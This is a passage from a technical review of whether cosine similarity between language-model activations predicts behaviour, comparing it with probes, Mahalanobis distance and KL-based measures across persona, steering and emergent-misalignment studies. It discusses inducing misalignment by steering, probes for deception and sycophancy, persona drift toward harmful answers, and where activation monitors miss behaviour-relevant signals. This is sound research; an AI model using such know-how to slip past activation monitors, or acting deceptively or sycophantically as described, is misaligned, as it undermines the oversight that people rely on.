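Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested whether a model behaves similarly under two personas that produce similar activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about 2,000 system prompts, each describing a persona. About 1,500 came from a collection of synthetic personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and 500 were literary characters.

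For each persona, the model answered 40 questions adapted from personality tests. Xu and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each response, subtracted the activation for a neutral prompt on the same question, and averaged the differences. The result is closer to a steering direction than to an ordinary last-token activation or a response mean, since it represents how the persona changes the model's state. The subtraction also removes much of the shared mean that would otherwise raise every cosine.

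They measured behaviour with 150 other questions about concrete situations, such as what to do when a stranger jumps a queue. Of these, 48 were multiple choice and 102 were open-ended. The behavioural distance between two personas was

$$d_{\text{behav}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,d_{\text{choice}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,d_{\text{emb}}$$

where $d_{\text{choice}}$ depends on how often the two chose the same options and $d_{\text{emb}}$ on the cosine between text embeddings of their open answers.

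Xu and colleagues then built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one persona from the 5% that behave most like it, and one from the 20% that behave least like it. A measure of activation similarity is right about a triplet if it places the persona that behaves more like the anchor closer to it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama, multiple choice only |
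|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Geodesic distance | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% | 65.2% |

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much personas vary in each direction. Geodesic distance does too, but it is measured along the shortest path through a network that links each persona to its nearest neighbours, instead of along a straight line.

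The cosine's accuracy of 61.5% is low for such an easy test. The persona that behaves differently had to be at least three times as far from the anchor as the similar one, and less extreme choices would probably give results closer to 50%. Errors in the behavioural labels can't explain much of the shortfall. In a check on 200 triplets, people agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time. If the other 13.9% of labels were wrong, and those errors were unrelated to the cosine's, its true accuracy would be about 66%.

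Two thirds of the behavioural distance comes from text embeddings, so personas that write in a similar style may count as behaving alike. Using embeddings also means the test partly compares one cosine with another, which could make the activation cosine look better than it is. The effect seems small, because accuracy falls only to 59.8% when the test uses just the multiple-choice answers.

The choice of token and layer could also have put the cosine at a disadvantage. The activation at the last token of a response may reflect how the text ends more than how the persona behaves, because the model has finished its answer by then. Xu and colleagues chose the layer sensibly, by its triplet accuracy on 200 held-out personas, but they probably measured that accuracy with geodesic distance, so a different layer might suit the cosine better.

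### Why the results differ

On a common scale, the results look closer but still clearly different. Suppose someone picks two system prompts at random from the study by Kwon and colleagues and guesses that the one with the higher cosine has the higher rate of the behaviour. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 mean the guess is right about 79% to 88% of the time. Xu and colleagues' 61.5% comes from comparisons selected to be easy.

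None of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same model, so the following explanations are interpretations, not findings.

One likely reason is that a fixed reference turns the cosine into something close to a linear probe. If $\hat a$ is an activation scaled to length 1, its cosine with $\mu$ is proportional to $\hat a \cdot \mu$. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the part of $\mu$ that all inputs share, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be the part that distinguishes the inoculated training examples. Then

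$$\hat a \cdot \mu = \hat a \cdot \mathbf{m} + \hat a \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

If the first term is about the same for every prompt, the ranking depends only on the second term, the projection onto a direction linked to the suppressed behaviour. Differences perpendicular to that direction have little effect on the ranking.

There is no such fixed direction when we compare two arbitrary personas. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents caution and the other two represent style of speech, and that personas A, B and C have the activations $(2, 3, 0)$, $(2, 0, 3)$ and $(-2, 3, 0)$. Then A and B are equally cautious, and C is reckless.

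| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A with B | 0.31 |
| A with C | 0.38 |
| A with a cautious reference, (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 |
| B with the same reference | 0.55 |
| C with the same reference | −0.55 |

When we compare the personas with each other, A looks more like C because the two speak in the same way. The reference perfectly separates the cautious personas from the reckless one. Most real references separate personas less cleanly, and $\mu$ in particular also reflects the topics of the training examples.

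The number of behaviours being predicted could also matter. Kwon and colleagues predict one behaviour at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues combine answers about morality, risk, social style, decision-making, values and communication. If two personas agree about risk but disagree about loyalty, a single cosine can't represent both facts.

However, arbitrary pairs are hard to compare by cosine even on one narrow task. In *From Associations to Activations*, the average correlation of 0.43 between the cosines of nouns and the model's forced choices corresponds to about 64% accuracy on the same scale. The study also compared each noun's five nearest neighbours by cosine with its five nearest by forced choice. On average, the two sets shared one noun, compared with about 0.005 expected by chance. A very high cosine between two nouns is therefore informative, even though most of the nearest neighbours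 differ between the two measures.

How well the cosine predicts behaviour may depend as much on how the model acquired the behaviour as on the reference vector. In the studies by Kwon and Li, models learned the behaviour through fine-tuning on the same examples that supplied the reference vector, so similarity to those examples should affect how far the behaviour spreads. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' personas come from system prompts alone.

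Li and colleagues compared three ways of making four models behave badly: fine-tuning them on insecure code, giving the original models a system prompt that told them to be evil, and showing them eight examples of evil answers. They then measured how evil scores related to distance from the insecure-code data, this time on an unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

| Source of the behaviour | Average correlation | Range across models |
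|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

A single reference is therefore not enough, because it predicted behaviour consistently only when the model had learned that behaviour from the data used to compute the reference. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't simply the adoption of an evil persona. That may be right, but the insecure-code data did not produce the prompted behaviour, so there was little reason to expect distance from those data to predict it. The average activation under the evil system prompt would have been a fairer reference.

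The persona data could help distinguish between these explanations. Someone could average the activations of the most reckless personas, rank the remaining personas by their cosine with that average, and compare the ranking with their answers to the questions about risk. A correlation near 0.8 would suggest that a suitable reference is what matters, while a weak correlation would suggest that fine-tuning plays a role.

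## Behaviour-relevant information that the cosine misses

Two activations can have a high cosine even when the model's responses will differ. The information that makes them differ may be a small part of a large vector, or it may be at other token positions. Even when the cosine reflects a shared trait, the model may not express that trait in its responses.

### A small component in a large vector

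Suppose the three coordinates of an activation represent topic A, topic B and a behavioural trait, such as willingness to give harmful advice.

| Activations | Topic | Trait | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) | same | opposite | 0.98 |
| (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) | different | same | 0.01 |

The cosine ranks these pairs in the wrong order for predicting the trait. A linear probe using only the third coordinate would predict it without error.

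If the topic component has length $t$ and the trait component has length $s$, two activations with the same topic and opposite traits have a cosine of

$$\frac{t^2 - s^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

With $t = 10$, the trait component would need a length of about 5.8 to lower the cosine to 0.5. Mean-centring doesn't help here. If half the prompts are about each topic, the mean is $(5, 5, 0)$, and subtracting it gives cosines of 0.96 and −0.96, still in the wrong order.

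The cosine retains some information about the trait. Two activations that share both topic and trait have a cosine of 1 instead of 0.98, so a researcher who held everything else constant could detect the difference. But ordinary prompts also vary in wording, length and style, any of which could easily change the cosine by more than 0.02.

### Thirty personas in three models

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in real activations. They wrote 30 personas that varied in formality, expertise, emotion and field of interest. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B each played them in 600 conversations with 15 assistant turns each. The researchers recorded the last-token activation before each response and tried to identify the persona from it, testing only on conversations they hadn't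 used for fitting.

They compared a linear probe with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the persona by a vote among the ten training activations with the highest cosine to the new one. They repeated the vote after projecting the activations onto either the ten main directions in the probe's weights or the ten directions along which the activations varied most. The table gives each method's AUC (chance is 0.50) at the deepest layer tested.

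| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine, whole activation | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine, ten directions from the probe | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, ten directions of greatest variance | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The cosine did little better than chance in Qwen and Mistral, although the probe extracted much more information from the same vectors. Reducing the vectors to their ten directions of greatest variance made the results slightly worse, so having fewer dimensions didn't help by itself. Much of the information about personas therefore seems to lie outside those directions, as the trait in the example does.

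The gap probably arises because the cosine gives every direction equal weight. Straight-line distance does the same, and its AUCs were within 0.02 of the cosine's, so measuring angle rather than distance doesn't explain the gap. Anisotropy doesn't explain it either. Mean-centring changed the cosine's AUC by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 leading components didn't improve it. The cosine also did about equally badly in Mistral and Qwen, although the average cosine between random activations was lowest in Mistral (0.21) and highest in Qwen (0.62).

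The gap was much smaller for single sentences. Sun and colleagues gave the models 1,000 sentences with five levels of sentiment and compared the results with those for the personas' five emotions. Projecting onto the probe's directions raised the cosine's AUC by 0.095 to 0.154 for emotions, but changed it by only −0.063 to 0.013 for sentences. They describe the mismatch as absent for sentences, which slightly overstates the result, because the probe still outperformed the cosine by 0.029 to 0.091. The emotion data also contained about nine times as many activations, and the gains for emotions shrank to between 0.046 and 0.081 when each task had about 1,000.

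The amount of data seems to matter a lot. When the researchers analysed each turn separately, they had only 600 activations per turn, or 20 per persona. The projection raised the AUC at the first turn by 0.089 in Llama, but in Qwen and Mistral it slightly lowered the AUC at the first turn and barely changed it at the last. Finding the useful directions may therefore take thousands of labelled activations.

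Sun and colleagues had set several criteria before the analysis. The results met the main one, which required the projection to help with personas but not with sentences. Two criteria about stability failed:

- The benefit of the projection was supposed to change by no more than 0.05 between the first and last turns. In Llama it changed by 0.053.
- When the researchers fitted one set of directions to all turns together, the AUC within those directions was supposed to change by no more than 0.03. It fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral.

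Llama missed the first criterion too narrowly for the result to mean much. However, the plan said that if that criterion failed, the researchers should run an extra test on activations from before the first user message. They didn't run it, on the grounds that they had seen no measurable build-up over the conversation. The second failure matters more in practice, because it suggests that directions which separate personas well early in a conversation may do so less well later.

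The study measured how well personas could be decoded but didn't test whether the activations predicted what the models wrote. The same 30 system prompts appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise their wording. Even if it identified the personas' traits, later layers might not use that information. Okamoto and Sarti's probes, for example, identified a conversation partner's expertise best at a layer where patching the activation had almost no effect. The gap between 0.97 and 0.77 in Llama is therefore not an estimate of how much better a probe would predict behaviour.

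### What earlier positions contribute

Even a perfect comparison of two last-token activations would leave out the activations at earlier positions. In each attention block, the model computes a key and a value from the activation at every position. It also computes a query at the last position, compares it with all the keys, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the last position's residual stream. The next-token distribution for a prompt of $n$ tokens is therefore a function of all the activations at layer $l$:

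$$p = F_l(x_{l,1},\, x_{l,2},\, \dots,\, x_{l,n})$$

The last-token cosine uses only the last token's activation, $x_{l,n}$. Suppose this activation is $(1, 0)$ in two prompts. An earlier token has the value vector $(0, 2)$ in one prompt and $(0, -2)$ in the other, and it receives half of the last position's attention. If the other positions add nothing, the last-token activations after the next attention block are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.

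The next token depends only on the final-layer activation at the last position, but the token after it also depends on activations at earlier positions in every layer. For example, a user might ask a model to name the capital of France and then introduce itself, once with a pirate system prompt and once with a doctor system prompt. If both responses begin with "Paris", the final-layer activations used to predict that word could be almost identical. The introductions would still differ, because the model can attend to the system prompt again when it writes them.

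Two equal last-token activations therefore don't imply equal responses, even though Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that this one activation can contain a lot of information about what comes later.

### Replacing the stored keys and values

While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key/value cache to avoid recomputing them. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, edited this cache to see whether similar internal states led to similar behaviour.

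The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and two of the 30 personas. Nurse Reyes is a terse emergency-room veteran, and Priya is an anxious, apologetic coding bootcamp graduate. The user always asked why their sourdough starter had died. The researchers recorded the cache while the model answered as Priya. They then gave the model the nurse's system prompt and, after every step, replaced the cache at certain layers with the cache from Priya's run.

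They measured internal similarity in two ways. For the cached values, they took the cosine with Priya's values minus the cosine with the nurse's. For the layer-28 activation, they took its distance from the nurse's average minus its distance from Priya's, using only the ten probe directions from their other study. A positive number on either measure means the model's state is closer to Priya's than to the nurse's.

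They measured behaviour by counting phrases typical of Priya, such as "bootcamp", "um" and "I'm so sorry". They also divided the number of distinct words by the total number of words, which gives a lower value for repetitive text.

| Layers replaced | Cached values, within those layers | Layer-28 activation | Priya phrases per 100 words | Distinct-word ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
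| 9–20 | 0.89 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that similar representations aren't enough to predict how a persona will be expressed. The cached values are weak evidence for this. Overwriting a layer's values makes them identical to Priya's, which guarantees high similarity scores in the replaced layers. When the researchers replaced layers 1–8, the values in other layers hardly moved towards Priya's, so it isn't surprising that the model kept answering as the nurse.

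The layer-28 activations are better evidence. In all six conditions where the researchers computed the layer-28 measure, its sign matched the persona whose phrases were more common. But it didn't indicate how strongly or how fluently the model expressed that persona. In three of the conditions, the activations were about equally close to Priya's, but the number of Priya phrases varied from 10.5 to 24.8 per 100 words, and some of the text was much more repetitive. Replacing every layer, for instance, led to output such as "three months, three months, three months".

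Behaviour also did not change in proportion to the cached values. When the researchers mixed the two personas' caches equally at layers 9–20, the cached-value score reached 0.65, or 73% of its level under full replacement of those layers. The text contained only 3.2 Priya phrases per 100 words, about 20% of the rate under full replacement.

Priya's cache also contains information about the words she had already written, so the model might have been continuing her text. As a control, Sun and colleagues computed both caches on the same sequence of tokens, so that only the system prompt differed. Replacing the middle, late or all layers still moved the layer-28 activation towards Priya, so her earlier words can't be the whole explanation. Replacing all layers moved the activation further than replacing only the late ones (2.83 against 2.42) but produced about a third as many Priya phrases.

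The researchers limit their claims to the one model, one question and one pair of personas they tested. They chose that pair because its activations were unusually far apart. Each condition had ten responses of up to 50 tokens, but the cached-value scores came from one response per condition. Many of the phrases they counted are hesitations, so garbled text can score highly. In a longer test with a few responses per condition, replacing all layers gave 26.9 phrases per 100 words, compared with 11.7 for an ordinary Priya prompt. The researchers say explicitly that they don't claim to have controlled the persona's behaviour. They also didn't compute cosines between whole activations, so the study is only indirect evidence about the last-token cosine.

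Another of their experiments suggests that little of a late-layer activation carries over to the next token. At every step, they pushed the activation at layer 24 or 28 towards Priya's average. In the three main settings, the change from that token to the next was almost exactly as large as the push and nearly opposite in direction. This could be because the model computes each token's activation mostly from the cache, and a push at layer 28 leaves most of the cache unchanged. That explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that the model restores its original state.

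### Traits that a model represents without expressing

Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't act on. For example, Zhao and colleagues' score flagged some requests as harmful even though the model complied with them.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied this gap in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned on insecure code, then subtracted the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones to get a misalignment direction. This direction was already detectable in the base model, where a classifier reached an AUC of about 0.89, yet the base model gave misaligned responses only 0.55% of the time.

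*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar evidence from GPT-4o, where a "toxic persona" feature can steer the model towards misalignment. The feature comes from an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations, so the representation seems to predate the training that turned GPT-4o into an assistant.

Drake and Eberstadt then tested whether their direction could cause misalignment in a model that hadn't had the source model's fine-tuning. They took the direction from a fine-tuned version of an instruction-tuned model and added it to the base model's activations. As controls, they added other directions of the same length.

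| Direction added to the base model | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55% |
| Random | 0.90% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.38% |
| Misalignment | 3.55% |

Across three further fine-tuning runs, the misalignment direction produced misaligned responses 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth run was left out because only one of its 251 coherent responses was misaligned, too few to compute a direction. These effects are small, about the size of the judge model's 2.2% rate of disagreement with GPT-4o about misalignment in a validation sample. However, judging errors could produce the difference only if they were more common in one condition, and the misaligned responses were spread over all eight test questions.

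Removing a direction had a larger effect. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour, but much of the misalignment remains without it.

The paper is inconsistent about which models fail to express the trait. In one section, Drake and Eberstadt write that steering the base model mostly makes it incoherent, and that it can't reliably express the misalignment it represents. But the base model is the recipient in the table above, and in a later test it expressed misalignment when they added the direction, while both instruction-tuned recipients resisted. That test used a single fine-tuning run and 400 responses per condition. The results suggest that the same kind of intervention can affect closely related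 models differently, but they don't establish that instruction tuning makes expression possible.

This would be a problem for anyone who reuses a cosine threshold from the base model on the instruction-tuned one. Adding the misalignment direction should generally move an activation closer to a misaligned reference vector in either model. If only the base model then behaves differently, the threshold would raise false alarms on the instruction-tuned model.

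A reference vector can also miss other forms of the same broad trait. Drake and Eberstadt computed misalignment directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for uneven variance in the activations, the cosines between these directions were 0.03 to 0.27. Separate runs on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so the differences between datasets aren't just noise between runs. An activation could therefore have a low cosine with a reference vector based on insecure code and still lead to misaligned advice.

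Traits that a model can express but usually doesn't may be common. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* classifies 28 of the 53 traits it tested in Qwen3-8B as latent but amplifiable by steering. The category is broad, covering any trait that scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by at least 10 points with it. The study obtained each steering direction by telling the model to display the trait, so the direction's existence doesn't show that ordinary prompts activate it.

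Models that represent a trait more strongly often express it more in their responses. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training data that shifted a model's activations further along an "evil" direction also led to more evil responses. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar pattern when they varied how they fine-tuned on insecure code. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank, while full fine-tuning updates every weight.

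| Fine-tuning method | Cosine between the activation shift and the misalignment direction | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The agreement is partly expected, because the researchers estimated the misalignment direction from LoRA models like these. With a cosine of 0.11, that direction accounts for only about 1% of the squared length of the shift. By contrast, all the instruction-tuned models moved back towards the base model, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code. That movement accounts for at least 56% of the squared length and doesn't distinguish the misaligned models from the others. These are shifts between models, not differences between two prompts, but a cosine between whole activations would also mostly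 reflect other components if the behaviour depended on one this small.

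## Measures that take account of behaviour, and checks on a cosine result

Cosine similarity gives every direction in activation space equal weight, although a behaviour may depend on only a few directions. Other measures weight directions using the spread of the activations, labelled examples, or the model's output computation. Measures that use more information about behaviour usually need more data or computing time.

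### Mahalanobis distance

Some alternatives to the cosine use only the two vectors. Parupudi compared 19 such measures, including one that ranks the entries within each vector and correlates the two rankings, so that a few very large entries can't dominate the result. In the nine text-embedding models with the most concentrated variance, this measure's correlation with sentence-similarity labels was on average 0.053 higher than the cosine's. In the other ten models, the best alternative improved on the cosine by only 0.001.

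Mahalanobis distance also uses the spread of activations in a dataset:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{(a-b)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-b)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. A difference counts for more if it lies in a direction where activations usually vary little.

In the earlier example with two topics and a trait, $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, 0, -1)$ have the same topic and opposite traits, while $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 10, 1)$ have different topics and the same trait. If both topics and both trait values are equally common and independent, the standard deviation is about 7.07 along the line between the topics and 1 along the trait. The topic difference has length 14.14 and the trait difference has length 2, so dividing each by its standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2 in both cases. The topic no longer outweighs the trait, but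 the trait gets no extra weight either. This may be why Mahalanobis distance beat the cosine by only about three percentage points in Xu and colleagues' test on personas.

The method needs no labels, but it needs many activations. With 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the dataset contains more than 4,096 activations. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks, avoids this problem by keeping only the leading principal components and shrinking the covariance, which stabilises the estimate. However, the discarded components can contain information about the behaviour. In Sun and colleagues' models, much of the information about personas lay outside the ten directions of greatest variance.

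*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps every dimension and standardises each one. This takes little compute and gives more weight to low-variance dimensions, where the paper finds the most informative anomalies. The paper applies the method to the change in activations between two layers, not to the activations themselves.

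Monitoring systems usually measure distance from a reference group. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the mean and covariance of activations from trusted data. With this approach, an unfamiliar but harmless prompt can look as suspicious as a dangerous one. Overfitting is another risk. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), which studies a robot's predictive model, Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of unfamiliar cases but was prone to overfitting the data used to set its threshold. A cosine measure was among the worst detectors.

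### Projection onto a behaviour direction

With examples that do and don't show a behaviour, a researcher can subtract one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction $v$. The projection of an activation onto it is

$$\frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|} = \|a\|\cos(a, v)$$

The calculation takes almost no time. Its quality depends on the examples, because $v$ includes anything else that differs between the two groups.

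Lu and colleagues used projection on the Assistant Axis to track what they call persona drift. Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. All three tested models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with code or writing, but drifted towards the role-playing end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever of three models played the user.

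To test whether drift predicts harm, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They paired each opening with each of 440 harmful follow-up questions and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. Openings further from the assistant end were followed by harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The projection therefore accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers.

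Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so a reading there was quite informative, more so than one far from it. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, but not which character it has moved towards.

Much of this information is also in the text. A regression on embeddings of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the model's next response. A monitor that uses only the user's messages might therefore do nearly as well, and the correlation with harm doesn't show how much the activations add.

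Lu and colleagues also provide causal evidence. They kept the projection from falling below a threshold at several layers, which reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

### Linear probes

A linear probe scores each activation $a$ as $w \cdot a + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. A simple probe projects activations onto the difference between the average activations of two classes, while logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the classes. Training is fast once the activations are stored, but collecting good labels can take a lot of work.

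*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It combines them with several ways of pooling tokens, including one that learns which tokens to attend to. The table shows the best AUROC for each behaviour on test data similar to the training data and on data from other sources.

| Behaviour | Similar data | Other data | Best detector on other data | Best direction for steering |
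|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 | Difference of averages | Difference of averages |
| Deception, second test | – | 0.706 | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 | Difference of averages, last token | Logistic regression, learned attention |

The deception results show how a probe can detect a correlate of deception. In the training data and the first test, the honest and deceptive responses are identical, and only the system prompt differs. In the second test the responses differ, and the best AUROC falls to 0.706. The probes may have learned mainly to recognise a situation that calls for deception, rather than a deceptive answer.

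The sycophancy probes could have used a different shortcut. A sycophantic response agrees with a false claim, but 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples also agree with the user, whose claim is true. A probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$ on such data. If the proportion is similar in the mathematics questions used as the other data, detecting agreement could account for most of the 0.879. The paper states that this was not checked.

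Steering along a direction can also change how a model judges a conversation without much changing what it writes. Llama read conversations from another source and answered whether each was high-stakes. At the greatest strength, steering along the difference of averages moved its answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. When Llama wrote responses under the same steering, the judge's average score for the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Each average came from 24 responses, and the researchers hadn't compared the judge with human raters.

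### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a measure from the unembedding matrix. They look for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. For two final-layer activations it takes the form

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top C\, b, \qquad C = \mathrm{Cov}(w)$$

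where $w$ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely.

For two activations after the final normalisation, using this inner product in the cosine formula gives the ordinary correlation between their logits across the whole vocabulary. Defining this measure requires only the model's weights, with no labels or example prompts.

The weakness of this correlation between logits is that it counts every token equally. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two prompts can have almost the same logits for all the tokens the model would produce after neither of them. Their correlation is then near 1 even if their most likely next tokens differ. The measure also ignores what later blocks do to an activation from an earlier layer.

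### A local measure of output change

Suppose an activation at some layer changes by $\delta$ and the rest of the network runs as normal. For a small change, the KL divergence between the original and new next-token distributions is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top F J\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, so $J\delta$ is the change in every logit. The formula equals half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Tokens the model would almost never produce contribute little, unlike in the causal inner product. Raising every logit by the same amount has no effect.

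The expansion has no term proportional to $\delta$ because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when $\delta$ is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the network's curvature drops out for the same reason, so the formula is the exact second-order term.

As an example, suppose the original activation is $(10, 10)$, the only possible next words are "hot" and "salty", and the model gives each a probability of 50%. Let

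$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two tokens, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,g^2$, where $p$ is the probability of "hot" and $g$ is the change in the gap between the two logits.

| $\delta$ | Length | Cosine with original | Change in gap | Predicted KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.99995 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.99995 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

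The first difference has a hundred times the effect of the second, although their lengths and cosines are the same.

Real models are also much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed $J^\top F J$ exactly for GPT-2 Small. The closest matrix that treats all directions equally had a relative error above 97% at every layer they tested. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. These directions changed with the context, so a matrix computed for one prompt may be wrong for another.

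The formula works well for small changes. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested it in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also switched off autoencoder features one at a time in Pythia-410M. The measured divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the formula's predictions and 0.896 with how strongly each feature was active. Neither test compared the formula with the cosine between two prompts.

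### Where the approximation breaks

For larger differences the formula can be badly wrong in either direction, as the two-word example shows.

| Starting probability of "hot" | Change in gap | Predicted KL divergence | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 99% | −5 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact expression that explains these errors. If $\Delta z$ is the full change in the logits and $p(t)$ is the distribution a fraction $t$ of the way along it, then

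$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta z^\top F(p(t))\,\Delta z\;dt$$

The approximation uses $F$ only at the starting point, and $F$ is largest when the model spreads its probability over several outputs. The prediction is therefore too high when the model starts with its probability spread out and ends with most of it on one output. It is too low when the model starts with most of its probability on one output and shifts it to another.

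The Jacobian also changes along the path between two activations, so the formula may predict almost no change even when that path crosses from one of Janiak and colleagues' stable regions into another.

When $\delta$ is the difference between two real prompts' activations at one position, the formula predicts only the effect of patching that activation, and leaves out the effects of differences at other positions.

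Shafran and Geva extend the method to later tokens by using a separate Jacobian and distribution for each position and adding up the effects. The sum still covers only small changes around one continuation, so it doesn't capture a switch to a different one.

Computing $J\delta$ for a single known $\delta$ takes about as much work as one or two runs of the later layers. The full matrix is too large to compute routinely in an 8-billion-parameter model, so Wang and colleagues use a rank-50 approximation that takes a few hundred partial runs per case. If both prompts have already been run, the exact KL divergence can be computed from their outputs, and the approximation saves no work. It is more useful for finding which part of a difference matters, or for screening many possible changes to one prompt.

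Taking account of the output's sensitivity can also improve probes. Shafran and Geva report that a unit step along an ordinary probe direction had a general effect on the output only 37.6% larger than a step in a random direction. When they restricted probes to directions that the output is sensitive to, median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by 3%.

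### Measuring outputs directly

All these measures are substitutes for comparing the outputs themselves. For the next token, this means running both prompts and computing the KL divergence. For whole responses, a researcher can sample responses under one prompt, have the model read each one under both prompts, and add up the divergences at every token:

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the next-token distributions under the two prompts. The average of this sum over many responses sampled from the first prompt's full distribution equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. This measure requires no judge, but a change in style can increase it as easily as a change in safety.

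To measure one trait, the researcher has to sample and score responses under both prompts, which can be slow when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 responses, the researcher needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An activation measure can help in such cases.

### Checking a reported cosine

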